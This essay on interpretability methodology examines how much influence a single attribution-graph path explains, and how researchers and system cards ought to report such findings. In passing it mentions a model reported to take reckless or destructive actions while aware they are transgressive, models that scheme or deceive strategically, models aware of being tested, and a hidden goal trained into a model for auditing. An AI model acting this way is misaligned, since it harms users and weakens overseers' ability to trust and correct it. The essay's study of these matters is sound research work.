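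The audit is good evidence that people can intervene usefully on a model they mostly don't understand. It is only weak evidence for or against a one-path explanation, because people can steer a model this way without tracing a path.

Nanda and colleagues would judge ambitious reverse engineering by its results on tasks, not by its approximation error. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders and break a model's activity into features. The error fell, but they couldn't say what anyone could do with a lower error that was still above zero. They learned more from tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Path shares have the same problem, because a reader who learns that a chain carries 19% of the influence instead of 8% still doesn't know what the explanation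 is good for.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He thinks it matters most when behaviour can't distinguish between hypotheses, for instance when a model might be scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative). He compares piecemeal experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, whereas a proper debugger exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. He wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient. He also admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests devised so far, so for now progress means passing gradually stricter tests.

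A commenter on Gao's post doubts that the goal is attainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter used to be more optimistic about answers that fall short of proof, but now thinks that self-repair and attention heads that work against the model's output make those answers hard to get in practice too.

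Other replies concern the usefulness standard itself. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* is broadly sympathetic, but notes that the proposal doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Nanda and colleagues do recognise the danger, and write that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a critic argues that a field that tries to measure both understanding and success at intervening ends up neglecting understanding. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worries that reasoning about payoffs steers people away from basic science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Another commenter answered that most progress is incremental.

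The two sides mostly have different tasks in mind. When Anthropic's researchers steered Sonnet 4.5, they could see at once whether its behaviour had changed. Gao's hard case is a model whose behaviour looks the same under both hypotheses, so researchers can't tell from its behaviour which one is true. The disagreement is smaller still because Nanda and colleagues count some tests of understanding as proxy tasks. In one, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

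### How much can an explanation leave out?

An omission does less harm if it soon becomes visible. The table applies this to four uses of a one-path account.

| Use of the account | Missing influence it can tolerate | How an omission would come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a feature to steer | most of it | the output doesn't change as expected |
| Predicting answers to new prompts | only what stays the same across prompts | some predictions fail |
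| Showing that a motive is present | most of it | an intervention on the motive has no effect |
| Ruling out a motive | almost none | possibly never |

A one-path account is most acceptable when it is used for steering. Someone who knows only that Texas-1 matters in the invented graph can switch it off and remove 0.28 of the output. The named chain carries 0.084 and error nodes supply 0.458, but neither figure affects the result. Birardi and Paulo's experiments suggest that the same is true in a real model. Their automatic diagram covered much more of the influence than the hand-made one, but steering with it changed the answer for only two more states.

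The researcher does need to know what else the feature does, and a path on one prompt doesn't show this. The Goodfire researchers changed which emoticons their model predicts by editing a single subcomponent, and they hope that later edits can avoid off-target effects by taking the model's other components into account. Nanda and colleagues say that a core difficulty in suppressing test awareness is checking that the new behaviour isn't a side effect of the intervention.

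A one-path account can leave out much less when it is used for prediction. Suppose that a new prompt names a small town in Texas instead of Dallas, and that the town activates the Texas features half as strongly and has no direct edge to "Austin". If the chain were the whole mechanism, the score for "Austin" would halve. In the invented graph, the routes from Dallas through Texas fall from 0.262 to 0.131, the direct edge's 0.13 disappears, and the 0.15 from "capital" stays, so the known part of the score is 0.281. If the 0.458 from error nodes is unchanged, the total is 0.739, a drop of about a quarter. But nobody knows what the error nodes represent, so their contribution could just as well vanish with the word "Dallas" and leave only 0.281. The prediction covers a wide range because the error share is large, and a more detailed account of the Texas route wouldn't narrow it much.

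Prompts also differ in which features they use, so a prediction about a new prompt needs evidence from more than one graph. Patel and colleagues found the intermediate place in nearly all of their prompts like the Dallas one. This is a much better reason to expect a Texas step in the next prompt than any single graph. Another commenter on Gao's post, a mathematician, asks whether every small region of the data could have an explanation without any one explanation covering them all. If so, collecting more graphs would support predictions only for prompts that resemble the ones already studied.

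Nanda and colleagues suggest testing an explanation by prediction, for example by finding a minimal edit to the prompt that changes the behaviour in a foreseen way, or by writing an adversarial example by hand. A partial account can pass such tests. Passing is stronger evidence if a rival path would have produced a different result. For example, replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" and getting "Sacramento" would be weak evidence for the Texas chain, since a shortcut from Oakland to Sacramento would produce the same answer.

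The evidence needed for a claim about a hidden motive depends on whether the claim is that the motive is present or absent. One path with a small share of the influence can show that a motive is present, provided that interventions confirm the path and the labels are right. To rule a motive out, a researcher has to show that nothing relevant lies in the error nodes, the pruned features, the inactive features or the attention patterns that the graph holds fixed. In the invented graph, a search through the labelled features would cover at most 0.542 of the influence, and the motive might contribute 0.02 on this prompt and dominate on another. Lindsey and colleagues list a related open problem, that a graph explains why a model behaved one way but not why it didn't behave another way.

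The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows that a clean result can easily mislead. The steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the rate without any awareness could be higher than 8%.

### How system cards word their findings

AI companies publish system cards to describe the abilities and risks of new models. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic includes attribution graphs among the methods used in the alignment assessment. Anthropic writes that "we experimented with interpretability methods" and describes them "as practical tools", presenting the graphs as an aid to investigation without claiming that they explain the model.

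The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains a stronger claim. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and Anthropic writes that "our interpretability analyses indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". "Indicate" is a hedge, but "is aware" is a definite claim about the model's state. The sentence doesn't name the method, so it doesn't show how Anthropic words findings from attribution graphs.

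Anthropic is claiming here that something is present, so a partial analysis could support it. The label is harder to support. A feature that people associate with wrongdoing might be active because the model represents its own action as wrong, or because the surrounding text is about forbidden actions. Ameisen and colleagues say their interpretations of features are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when the features are active. A reader would want to know in how many cases the features were active, whether they were also active when the model merely read about such actions, and whether suppressing them changed what the model did. Even a summary could include a phrase such as "in most of the cases we examined", if that is what the researchers found.

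### What to report with a path

Someone who publishes a path as an explanation could report seven more pieces of information with it. The software already has the numbers for most of them once it has built the graph.

- The path's share before pruning. Pruning and rescaling raised the chain's share in the invented graph from 0.084 to 0.131 without any change in the model.
- The total for its supernodes, with the number of features in each. This total changes less than a single path's share when a larger transcoder splits a feature in two.
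- The strongest rivals, including any path with a larger share than the named one. For the Texas chain, these are the late error node (0.22) and the direct edge from "Dallas" (0.13).
- The error share, separate from the influence that pruning removed. At the default threshold, the invented graph loses 0.458 to error nodes and 0.148 to pruning. A reader can recover the second amount by asking for a larger graph, but not the first.
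- The results at several pruning thresholds, since the default is arbitrary.
- The results of removing the path's features and of keeping only those features, with the steering strength, the layer range and what happened to the rest of the model.
- The number of prompts, both those that the researcher tried and those on which the path appeared. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, chose their case studies from the minority of graphs that gave satisfying insight, and a reader can't judge from the successes alone how typical a case is.

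Thresholds can also weaken the researcher's own claim. The next table shows how the Texas account changes as the invented graph shrinks, with deleted nodes counted as unexplained.

| Node threshold | Features left | Dallas through Texas and Say | All routes from Dallas through Texas | Influence traced to tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | all five | 0.192 | 0.262 | 0.542 |
| 0.9 | Texas-1, Say-1, Say-2 | 0.126 | 0.196 | 0.476 |
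| 0.8 (default) | Texas-1, Say-1 | 0.084 | 0.154 | 0.394 |

The direct edge from "Dallas" stays at 0.13 whether or not the graph is pruned. The Texas routes are barely stronger than this edge at the default threshold but twice as strong in the full graph, because the Texas step uses several similar features and pruning deletes the weaker ones. A researcher who reports only the pruned graph could therefore overstate how much depends on Texas-1 and understate how much depends on Texas.

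### The Dallas claim, rewritten

"The model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin" doesn't mention features for saying "Austin", so the figure that fits it is 0.262, the total for all routes from Dallas through Texas features. The grouped chain through the Say features, at 0.192, is part of that total. With the invented graph's numbers, a fuller statement would be:

"On this prompt, about 26% of the influence on 'Austin' runs from 'Dallas' through features for Texas, including 19% that also passes through features that promote the answer. A direct connection from 'Dallas' carries another 13%, and the word 'capital' supplies 15%. The remaining 46% comes from activity that the features don't capture."

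The figures 26, 13, 15 and 46 add up to 100, so no part of the total goes unmentioned. The statement also avoids "because" and "hinges on", which would imply that the answer depends on Texas. The shares don't establish that. The statement would still be true if removing the Texas features in a real model left "Austin" as the top answer.

A caption needs a shorter statement, such as "'Dallas' promotes 'Austin' partly through Texas features (26% of influence) and partly directly (13%), with 46% unexplained." This is about twice as long as the original. If there is room for only one number, it should probably be the unexplained share, because readers can't guess that from the diagram. A caption with no numbers can still be accurate if it reads "one route runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin" instead of "the model goes."

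The wording also depends on the account's purpose. A researcher who wants to steer the model could write that suppressing the Texas features lowers the score for "Austin", and state the strength of the suppression. A researcher who looked for a hidden motive could write that none appeared among the features that carry the traced 54% of the influence. Few readers would take this to mean that the model has no hidden motive, because it states how much of the influence was traced.

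### What the longer claim costs

A claim with five percentages is harder to remember, quote and build on than a three-word chain, so readers may skip the numbers and keep the chain. Lombrozo's results give some reason to think readers would use the numbers, since her participants relied much less on simplicity once she gave them the relevant number. But nobody has tested whether path shares affect readers of circuit papers in the same way.

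The percentages are also less robust than they look, because they describe the local replacement model and would change with a different transcoder or rule for handling signs. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report replacement scores that imply unexplained shares of 39% with a cross-layer transcoder and 63% with per-layer transcoders. Researchers should therefore name the method next to the number, round the number ("about a quarter") and avoid ranking papers by their shares.

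A researcher can also inflate a path's total by drawing broader supernodes. A single supernode containing every feature in the invented graph would carry 0.362 of the influence from tokens, more than the Texas account does, but would explain nothing. A total is informative only alongside a list of the features in each supernode and a test of whether the label fits them.

Gao describes an incentive that would slow the adoption of any such practice. Stricter tests make results look less impressive, and nobody wants to publish a paper that seems no better than earlier work. A paper that reports 26% will look weaker than one that presents the same chain with no number, although its readers learn more. Gao proposes that the field value rigour more. Reviewers could start by asking for the error share in every circuit paper, which the software can calculate without new experiments.
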